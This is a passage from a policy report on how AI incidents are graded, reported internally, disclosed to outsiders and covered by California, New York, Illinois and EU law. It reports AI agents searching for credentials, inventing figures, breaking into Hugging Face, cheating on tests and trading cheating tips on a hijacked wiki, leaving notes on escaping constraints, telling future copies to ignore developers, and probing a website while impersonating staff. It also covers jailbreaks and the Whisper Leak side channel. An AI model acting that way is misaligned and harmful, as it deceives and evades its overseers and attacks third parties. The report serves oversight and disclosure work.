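Searching public pages is a normal part of research, but the model overreached by looking for strangers' passwords. The overreach ranks above the lowest tier because the model was trying to get around an ordinary access control, but well below the highest because it did not resist anyone who tried to stop it.

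Presenting invented figures as real is lying to the user. Someone in a hurry might believe them, but comparing them with the company's published accounts would expose the lie, and the transcript would show where the figures came from. This also falls between the lowest and highest tiers.

**Severity and escalation.** Suppose a company has four response levels that match the tiers. It should set the level by the higher of the two scores, because a break-in is serious even if the agent freely admits to it. This case would be level two if none of the keys worked. The on-call engineer would stop the run, tell the user that the figures were false, open a record and have someone search for the same behaviour elsewhere. If a key did work, the model entered somebody else's account, and the case would be level three. The security team would then take over, warn the key's owner that day and cut the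 model's internet access in similar tasks. At level four, which is for an agent that resists an investigation or a shutdown, the company would call an executive at any hour and stop every copy of the model.

Both scales measure conduct and leave out harm. An agent that wipes a hospital's records through an honest mistake would get the lowest score on both, though the hospital needs help at once. Conduct can also be serious without causing harm. In another of the six incidents, an unreleased model from the Astra family wrote instructions into the summaries it used to track its own work, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. This may have harmed nobody, but few engineers would want to delay a response. A company therefore needs a third scale for actual and likely harm, and should respond to whichever of the three scores is highest.

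### Who can stop a test or a deployment

Stopping a test wastes some computing time and may annoy a researcher, so anyone on call should be able to do it without asking. Stopping a large training run is much more expensive, and withdrawing a released model cuts off customers who may depend on it. More senior people should make those two decisions, and one of them must be reachable at any hour. Restarting should require more authority than stopping, along with a written reason. Otherwise, everyone will press the engineer who stopped the run to resume it.

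OpenAI's responders now pause tests by default after a severe alert. According to Parekh, by late September the company had also paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine AI companies, found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. At OpenAI, leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on risk. The index recommends removing that power.

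There is a case for letting executives overrule a company's safety group. They answer for the company's decisions, and a safety group that nobody could overrule might block a product on weak evidence. But an override that nobody hears about is dangerous. Requiring executives to put each override in writing and send it to the board would preserve their authority and make it harder to use carelessly.

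### Why internal reports stall

Models cheat in tests so often that staff stop seeing it as news. On METR's hardest tasks, at least one in six successful runs by frontier models involved cheating, according to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). In tests the UK AI Security Institute published in July, every frontier model it examined cheated or tried to. An engineer who filed an urgent report each time would soon be ignored. Staff usually fix the test and move on, which is sensible when a model has taken a shortcut but not when it is learning to break through security controls. Grading failures gives staff a reason to treat the two differently.

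Some reports stall because nobody is responsible for the problem. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a largely dormant German wiki and used it for roughly two months to trade tips on cheating in tests, writing about 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI handled this as misalignment, much like a research finding, whereas the Hugging Face break-in went through the usual security response.

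The distinction makes some sense because the break-in had security consequences for another company, but agents that use someone else's website to coordinate cheating are a problem for both teams. OpenAI has separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents, so a case like this could be missed under both. One named person should be responsible for each case until someone closes it, whichever plan applies.

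The evidence that product deadlines delay reports is less direct. CNAS, a Washington think tank, argues that companies racing to release models and justify enormous investments may spend too little on alignment research, which is slow. The same pressure applies to a worrying report that arrives just before a launch, when investigating it could postpone the release and the person who raised it may have no say over the schedule.

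Company lawyers also worry about incident records, as Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). A plaintiff suing for damages has to show harm, and an incident record is a company's own description of harm, which a court can order it to hand over. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits pending. McGregor argues that the companies best placed to understand AI failures are therefore the most reluctant to document them. Many instead collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without mentioning harm.

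In June 2026, he advised companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into new engineering requirements in a way that does not add to the company's liability. After the GitHub case, for example, engineers might receive a rule that agents must never search for credentials, and a test to check that they don't.

Recording failures as rules is a practical way to get lawyers to allow record-keeping at all, but a rule tells engineers what to change without telling them what happened. Those details may matter when the next model gets around the rule, and lawyers editing to limit liability may remove them. A better arrangement would let engineers keep the full factual record and have lawyers advise on who sees it. Having no record is also risky for the company. After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 US states demanded that evidence be preserved, and a company that had written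 nothing down would struggle to show that it had acted responsibly.

### Channels for staff

Employees need another way to report concerns when the normal route fails. OpenAI opened an anonymous reporting line, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. Under OpenAI's published *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff can write or speak to the line without giving a name, and the compliance team can reply without learning who they are. The policy bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, and its definition of retaliation includes gradually isolating a colleague.

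OpenAI's policy sets firmer procedures for reports of misconduct than for AI safety concerns. When someone reports fraud or harassment, OpenAI aims to reply within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee, but under the policy this process has no deadline and is not a formal investigation. OpenAI says the goal is to improve safety decisions by giving staff another way to have their concerns considered. The process suits a debate over whether a model is ready for release, but it is a poor fit for a report that agents have escaped their sandbox, because someone has to establish what happened.

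In September 2026, OpenAI added a process for deciding which incidents to make public. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment teams review it. Cases that are ready for disclosure should be public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, typically involving third parties, take longer. An employee who is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. The appeal gives employees a way to revive a stalled report, but it offers little help if senior leaders are the ones holding it up.

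Staff can also go to the authorities, though whistleblower protections in the United States vary by state. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* explains that California's general whistleblower law protects people who disclose illegal acts, while New York's also covers serious and specific risks to public health or safety. The difference matters because a model can behave dangerously without anyone breaking a law.

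California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees who reasonably believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these protections apply only to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains servers and finds the agents' message board might not qualify. The threshold for catastrophic risk is also high, and a wiki of cheating tips would fall far below it.

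OpenAI's policy covers more people. It applies to everyone who works for the company and tells them they can contact any outside authority, including the California Attorney General's hotline, without telling OpenAI first. Federal law had no protection specific to AI safety disclosures when a bipartisan group of senators proposed one in May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*.

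The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a person from criticising Meta. The institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and urged both to create and publicise one.

### What employees told reporters

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI employees began describing earlier events to journalists. According to CNAS, one told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Reuters reported that an agent had left notes in OpenAI's infrastructure, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. This may be the same episode that OpenAI described in its August report, in which agents left notes on an internal server in May.

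The German wiki became public on September 4 through outside research and Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), which also relied on two people familiar with the matter. As Nolan summarises the story, employees had known about the wiki for weeks and said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial does not cover the claim about executives. The company did not give the date it learned of the wiki in its public statement.

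On October 1, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Washenko (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* that they had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety group.

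OpenAI's policy protects reports to public authorities but treats unauthorised disclosure to other outsiders as misconduct. A company has good reasons to guard its secrets, and a safety group may be no better at keeping them than anyone else. Still, colleagues who don't know exactly what the three employees shared may conclude that talking about safety is risky and become more cautious about using the internal channels too.

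### Do these channels work?

There is little evidence on whether employees take a greater risk by reporting internally or by going outside the company. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, warns that reporting internally may increase the personal risk, and cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure shows that internal reporters do face retaliation, but not that going outside is safer. If nine in ten whistleblowers tell their employer first, they would make up about nine in ten of the cases even if both routes were equally risky.

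OpenAI's recent disclosures are also hard to interpret. In October it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). More disclosure is a good sign, but it would be better evidence about the staff channels if OpenAI revealed whether an employee, a monitor or a search of old records uncovered each case.

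The wiki is the clearest test so far of internal reporting, which did badly. If the employees' account is right, people at OpenAI knew for weeks while the public heard nothing. Twelve days after Reuters published the story, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and announced its new process. The Reuters story may not have been the only cause, since OpenAI was already under pressure over Hugging Face.

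Companies could provide better evidence without naming anyone. They could publish how many safety concerns staff raised each year, how long it took to decide on each one, how often someone stopped a test or delayed a release as a result, and how many of the people who spoke up were still at the company a year later.

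## How users, researchers and affected companies report failures

People outside an AI company are often the first to see one of its systems fail, but they cannot read the transcripts or page an engineer. Users can report a failure through a feedback button, and researchers may be able to report one through a bug bounty. A company attacked by an AI agent may not know which developer to contact.

### Telling the developer

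Feedback buttons are the easiest way to report a failure and the least informative. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe trying the one in Google's products. They could mark an answer as unsafe but couldn't describe the method that had produced it. Nobody acknowledged the complaint, and they had no way to follow it up. Developers can learn from such a button that thousands of people dislike something, but it is little use for reporting a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards.

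Many developers also have a security contact, usually an email address or a web form. Companies set these up for ordinary software faults, such as leaks of company data or broken logins. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, though SpaceXAI offers a separate safety address. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 with evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply.

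Bug bounties pay outsiders for useful reports. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened one for safety problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities. It covers attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data, provided the attack works at least half the time. That threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but an attack that works one time in ten could still hurt many people if millions use the agent. The programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI runs a private programme for those that could help someone make a biological weapon. In July, it doubled that programme's top reward to $50,000.

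The private programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers to keep everything they find confidential. At Anthropic, this applies even after the company has fixed the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that participants may not be free to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Both do this kind of testing, so they have a stake in better terms, but their objection is sound. Secrecy is much easier to justify for the prompts and the dangerous answers than for the fact that a flaw existed and how long the fix took.

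Anthropic's newer channel for reporting jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks is unpaid but requires no confidentiality agreement. Researchers may tell other developers, and may publish once they and Anthropic agree on the timing. The company opened the channel after a reported jailbreak led the US government to suspend access to the model within days of its launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, determines how open a channel is.

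### The 2025 proposal and what came of it

Cybersecurity dealt with much of this long ago through coordinated disclosure. A researcher privately tells the vendor about a flaw, allows a limited time for a fix, and then publishes the findings. If several vendors share the flaw, a neutral body can tell them all. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this for software since 1988.

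*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and their co-authors, proposed a similar system for AI. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts: a standard flaw report, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a centre that passes each report to every developer affected. A "flaw" here is any condition or behaviour that lets a system violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet, so the term is broader than "incident".

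**Standard reports** have progressed the furthest. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. Their forms ranged from seven to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Most asked for the model's name but not its version or how the person had accessed it, details engineers need to reproduce a fault.

The FLARE-AI reporting form opens with questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities, because merely possessing the evidence can be a crime. Everyone else must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30 in total. FLARE-AI then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests who should receive it.

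The tool went online in July 2026 as a demonstration. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that only a few organisations were receiving reports from it. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but it is too early to know whether developers will fix flaws any faster.

**Legal protection.** Testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use, so researchers risk being banned or sued. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But that policy may not cover research on a model's behaviour, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to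 support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a standard promise to protect researchers who test AI systems in good faith. Companies that adopt it agree not to sue these researchers for testing their systems, and to support them if a third party does. The promise binds only the companies that sign up. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's questions.

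Criminals who get caught could abuse such promises by claiming to be researchers. Security policies address this by making protection depend on conduct. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, researchers must do no more than they need to prove a flaw exists, and must not copy or delete data. This rule is harder to apply to jailbreaks, because the proof is a harmful answer. A workable version would let researchers stop at the first clear sign of failure and leave the harmful details out of the report.

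*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could pass each report to every organisation it concerns. Reports would carry tags, and organisations would subscribe to the tags they wanted to follow. Meta might follow "Llama 3.3", one of its models, while a government agency followed everything tagged as cybersecurity. FLARE-AI can prepare a report for many recipients, including CERT, but in August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for an independent clearinghouse to grade jailbreaks and oversee the fixes.

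A clearinghouse would hold a list of unfixed flaws that attackers would want to steal. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by storing nothing centrally, but as a result it cannot be used to publish how many flaws people reported or how long each company took to fix them. A clearinghouse could publish those figures, which would put pressure on slow developers. It could reduce the risk of theft by deleting the technical details of a flaw once every affected company had them.

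### A flaw in many companies' models

Whisper Leak, which two Microsoft researchers disclosed in 2025, shows how this works without a clearinghouse. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as they write it. Encryption hides the words, but anyone watching the connection can see the size and timing of each piece. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) examined whether these patterns reveal the subject of a conversation.

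Researchers put 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering to 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to recognise the pattern of the money laundering conversations. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that rewards both finding the target conversations and avoiding false alarms. The researchers then estimated that, if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic, a spy could catch at least 5% of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 models. This estimate is a projection from test data. A government could use the same method to look for people asking about protests.

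In June 2025, the researchers notified 28 providers. OpenAI and xAI fixed the flaw in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, in October. OpenAI's fix adds a random amount of meaningless text to each piece, so its size no longer reveals the length of the words. Microsoft adopted the same method and Mistral a similar one. In a test on one model hosted by Microsoft, the added text lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, but Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) judges that the attack is no longer a practical risk there.

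Other providers declined to fix it, and several never replied despite repeated reminders. The researchers gave every provider about five months before publishing in November. They named the companies that had acted but not those that had refused, so users of other chatbots could not tell whether their provider had rejected the warning or ignored it.

This was close to the best case for reporting a failure. The researchers had help from Microsoft's security response centre in contacting vendors, and engineers could fix the fault without retraining a model because it lay in the software that delivers answers. An independent researcher reporting a jailbreak has neither advantage. Yet most of the providers contacted in this case are not among the companies the researchers credit with a fix. A clearinghouse could have kept a public record of which providers acted, though it could not have forced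 the others to do so.

### Public incident databases

People can also report failures to the public through the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor began work on in 2018 so that companies would stop repeating one another's mistakes. Anyone can submit a report, anonymously if they wish. Editors decide which reports to accept and group those about the same event into one incident.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify each incident reported in the database by severity of harm, EU AI Act risk tier, cause, and risk area, with seven broad areas and 24 narrower ones. Researchers can then look for trends without reading every case.

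MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test of this method. Two human reviewers separately classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on an answer for each. Eight models classified the same incidents, and the team compared the models' answers with the agreed ones. As the human standard, the team used how often the two reviewers had agreed before their discussion.

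The reviewers often disagreed. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, and where large disagreements lower the score more than small ones, they scored 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the EU risk tiers. Four of the eight models initially did worse than chance on the EU tiers. The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 analyse the models' errors and suggest clearer instructions. With these, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human standard on all five classifications.

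The team improved the instructions on the same ten incidents it used for the final score, so the instructions may work less well on new incidents. MIT plans a larger study with some cases held back.

The human standard is also too low. Suppose two reviewers agree on six cases out of ten and settle the other four by adopting one reviewer's answer. On average, each reviewer matches 80% of the final answers. A model that matches 65% would beat the human standard of 60% agreement while doing worse than the reviewers' average.

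Even with a better classifier, the counts would not measure how often AI fails. An incident enters the database only if people notice it, make it public and submit it, and in practice a journalist usually makes it public. If AI systems fail 1,000 times a year and the press covers 2% of those failures, the database can record about 20. If reporters become more interested and cover 4%, that number doubles even though the systems fail no more often.

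The 2026 incidents show how large this effect can be. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a total of seven more incidents, some of them many months old. A chart based on publication dates would show a surge in failures that month, although the surge was in disclosures.

News coverage also favours some harms over others. A deepfake scam that costs a company millions makes a good story, but someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm may never learn that AI was involved. McGregor had hoped companies and governments would contribute their own records, which would correct some of this bias, but eight years on, few have. Companies fear lawsuits, and he thinks governments find it politically hard to collect data that could get powerful firms sued. He advises governments to start with security incidents, where sharing data is already normal.

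The databases are still useful for finding out whether and how something has gone wrong before, but they are a poor guide to whether AI is getting safer.

### Warnings between companies

A public database is too slow to stop an attack that is under way, so developers have a private channel for urgent matters. In March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with models, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum also designed the system to comply with competition law, which limits what rivals can tell one another.

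The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its May 2026 brief does not describe them or report how often members shared anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the channel, which it could do without revealing secrets.

The July break-ins showed that the Forum's membership also limits whom it can warn. OpenAI's public post prompted Anthropic to search its records. Even a quick warning through the Forum would not have gone to Hugging Face or the UK AI Security Institute, because neither is a member. The channel suits warnings about a jailbreak that works on several members' models, but an escaped agent is most dangerous to the organisations it might attack, and nearly all of those are outside the Forum. The Forum says it wants to include more developers and explore sharing with governments.

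In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which includes the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced plans for a broader effort called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). The exchange would share information about threats from AI agents.

On November 9, several countries and companies signed the Paris Call, which the Dutch government published on Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration calls rapid alert systems "essential". Companies and governments would share warnings about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI, both among themselves and with each other. The warnings would also cover early signs of serious harm, which many reporting rules leave out.

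But the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing such information and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. They did not commit to building any particular system. The text names nobody to receive an alert and sets no deadline for sending one. The French group CeSIA says the Call lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

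The list of signatories is also incomplete. The Dutch version lists nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, citing the Canadian prime minister's office, gives six countries and ten companies and says that others can still join. Google, Meta and Amazon are on neither list. Hugging Face's signature is valuable because the company has itself been affected by an AI system failure.

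### When the victim does not know whose agent it was

Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI's responders happened to find Hugging Face's stolen credentials. If the agents had hidden or deleted the credentials, the two companies might have kept investigating separately for much longer.

A company in this position first needs someone at each developer who can be reached at any hour and can search the records of that developer's agents. A feedback form or a bounty programme is not enough. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should tell outsiders how to report serious incidents, but a victim who cannot identify the one responsible would have to contact them all.

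FLARE-AI has the same difficulty. It chooses recipients automatically from the model's name, which the victim doesn't know, although the victim could select every developer by hand. A neutral body such as CERT could send one enquiry to all the developers. It should also contact testing companies, because the organisation running an agent may not have trained the model. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated staff during an outside evaluation involving Trajectory Labs.

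The victim also needs to give developers search terms without exposing its secrets. It could start with times, network addresses and any text the agent left behind. For stolen passwords or keys, it could send a cryptographic hash, a code computed from the password or key that identifies it without revealing it. Each developer could then check whether anything in its transcripts produces the same code. Anthropic's second search of its own records showed that a developer can do this on a very large scale.

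A developer that finds no evidence its system was involved should say which records it searched. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents, so a denial based on that search could have been honest but wrong.

None of this helps if the attacker ran an open model on its own computers, because no developer would have a transcript. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June 2026 that such models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. A victim of such a worm would have only its own logs and those of any other victims who came forward.

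## What the law requires companies to report

Three US states and the European Union require the developers of the most capable models to report certain failures to a government, though no law requires a company to answer a researcher's email or join an industry forum. The EU's requirement has applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026, so both were in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Whether either one covered the break-in is still open to argument.

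California was the first state to act, with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and lawmakers in New York and Illinois adopted its definition of a reportable event. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning behind the law: lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore makes companies produce evidence about the risks but leaves most safety decisions to them. The amount of evidence from incident reports depends on which events companies must report.

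### What the states call a critical safety incident

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident", a term that all three states define identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

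1. Someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves), and a person dies or suffers physical injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures someone.
4. The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

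For this purpose, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

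The law sets a very high bar for reporting. If a thief copied the weights of even the most dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. If an agent openly hacked several companies and cost them $900 million without injuring anyone, the incident would fall outside all four categories, because the loss would be below $1 billion and the agent would not have deceived its developer.

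Amendments to earlier drafts narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis. The Act's chapter on whistleblowers still uses a slightly broader definition, which counts a theft of weights even if it only damages property. That definition affects which employees are protected but does not change what a company must report.

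The high bar also weakens the most urgent duty in the law. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, a California developer has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. But three of the four categories of critical safety incident require harm that has already happened. If an agent got into a hospital's systems and could shut down its ventilators at any moment, the 24-hour duty would start only after the first patient was hurt, unless the agent had also deceived its developer. The law does not clearly require the developer to alert anyone before then, though any sensible company would call the hospital.

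### Deadlines, contents and penalties in the three states

In ordinary cases, a California developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The report only has to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

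Members of the public can also file reports, through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, so Hugging Face could have filed one itself. Cal OES must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review reports from anyone else.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Polk, a law firm, says it places much the same requirements as California's law on all frontier developers. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they must contain the same four items as in California. The deadline is shorter than California's, at 72 hours.

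Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. New York's governor described a later start in her memo on signing the RAISE Act, where she wrote that the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

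A three-day deadline can arrive much earlier if it starts when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred rather than when it determines that one has. For example, a company may have good grounds to believe a model deceived its engineers while they are still arguing about whether it did. New York could clarify this, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has broad power to write rules under the Act.

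Lawyers disagree on when Illinois's incident-reporting duty begins. Wilson Sonsini says most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the duties on safety frameworks and independent audits following later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties "beginning January 1, 2028." The 2027 date is more likely because Wilson Sonsini explicitly separates the duties that start first from those that start later, and a developer that prepares for 2027 loses little if the duty starts in 2028.

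The fines are small for companies of this size. Only California's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The maximum had been $10 million, according to a committee amendment history. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller frontier developers must report but face no fine under that clause if they don't. New York allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

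SB 53 has other provisions that could bring a failure to the state's attention. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. They must also follow their own published safety frameworks, which must explain how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A company can therefore break the law by how it handles an event it had no duty to report. The quarterly summaries cover only the assessments a company decides to carry out. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty can give companies a reason to assess less, unless the law also sets a minimum.

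### What the EU calls a serious incident

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. They must report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. By default, models with systemic risk include any trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

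Article 3 defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system's failure leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU and American definitions treat the chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice very differently. If one user follows the advice and ends up in intensive care, the EU definition covers the event, because indirect harm to a single person is enough. California's definition almost certainly would not, since the developer has not lost control of the model and one patient is far short of 50. However, California's fourth category might cover a model that tampers with its developer's monitoring but harms nobody, which the EU definition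 does not cover.

The Act does not specify how many days "undue delay" allows, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused.

Commitment 9 of the code bases the deadline for a first report on the type of harm. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other kinds of harm. These periods start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

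These reports must contain far more than American ones. The first report must give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, and the company's response so far. Later reports add the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, and any patterns the company noticed beforehand, such as near misses.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have a separate duty to report serious incidents, but in practice it will apply to little until those dates. The duty on general-purpose models was not postponed.

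Fines under the Act are much larger than those in the United States. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained that power on August 2, 2026, a year after the duty began and about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
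| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | AI Act, with Commitment 9 of the code |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Probably January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
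| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| First report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm |
| Follow-up | Optional amendment | Not among the four required items | Not part of the 72-hour duty | Updates every four weeks and a final report |

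### The Hugging Face breach under the state definition

Arnold and Llerena compared the breach with the state definition in July, within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Three of the four categories don't apply, because nobody was hurt and the losses were far below $1 billion. The breach fell short of the definition of catastrophic risk only in the scale of the damage. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in that definition.

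That leaves the fourth category, and each of its elements has to be present.

**Deception against the developer.** In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met this element, since they had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents might simply have used every means available to solve the task, and no public information at that point showed whether they had tried to hide their actions.

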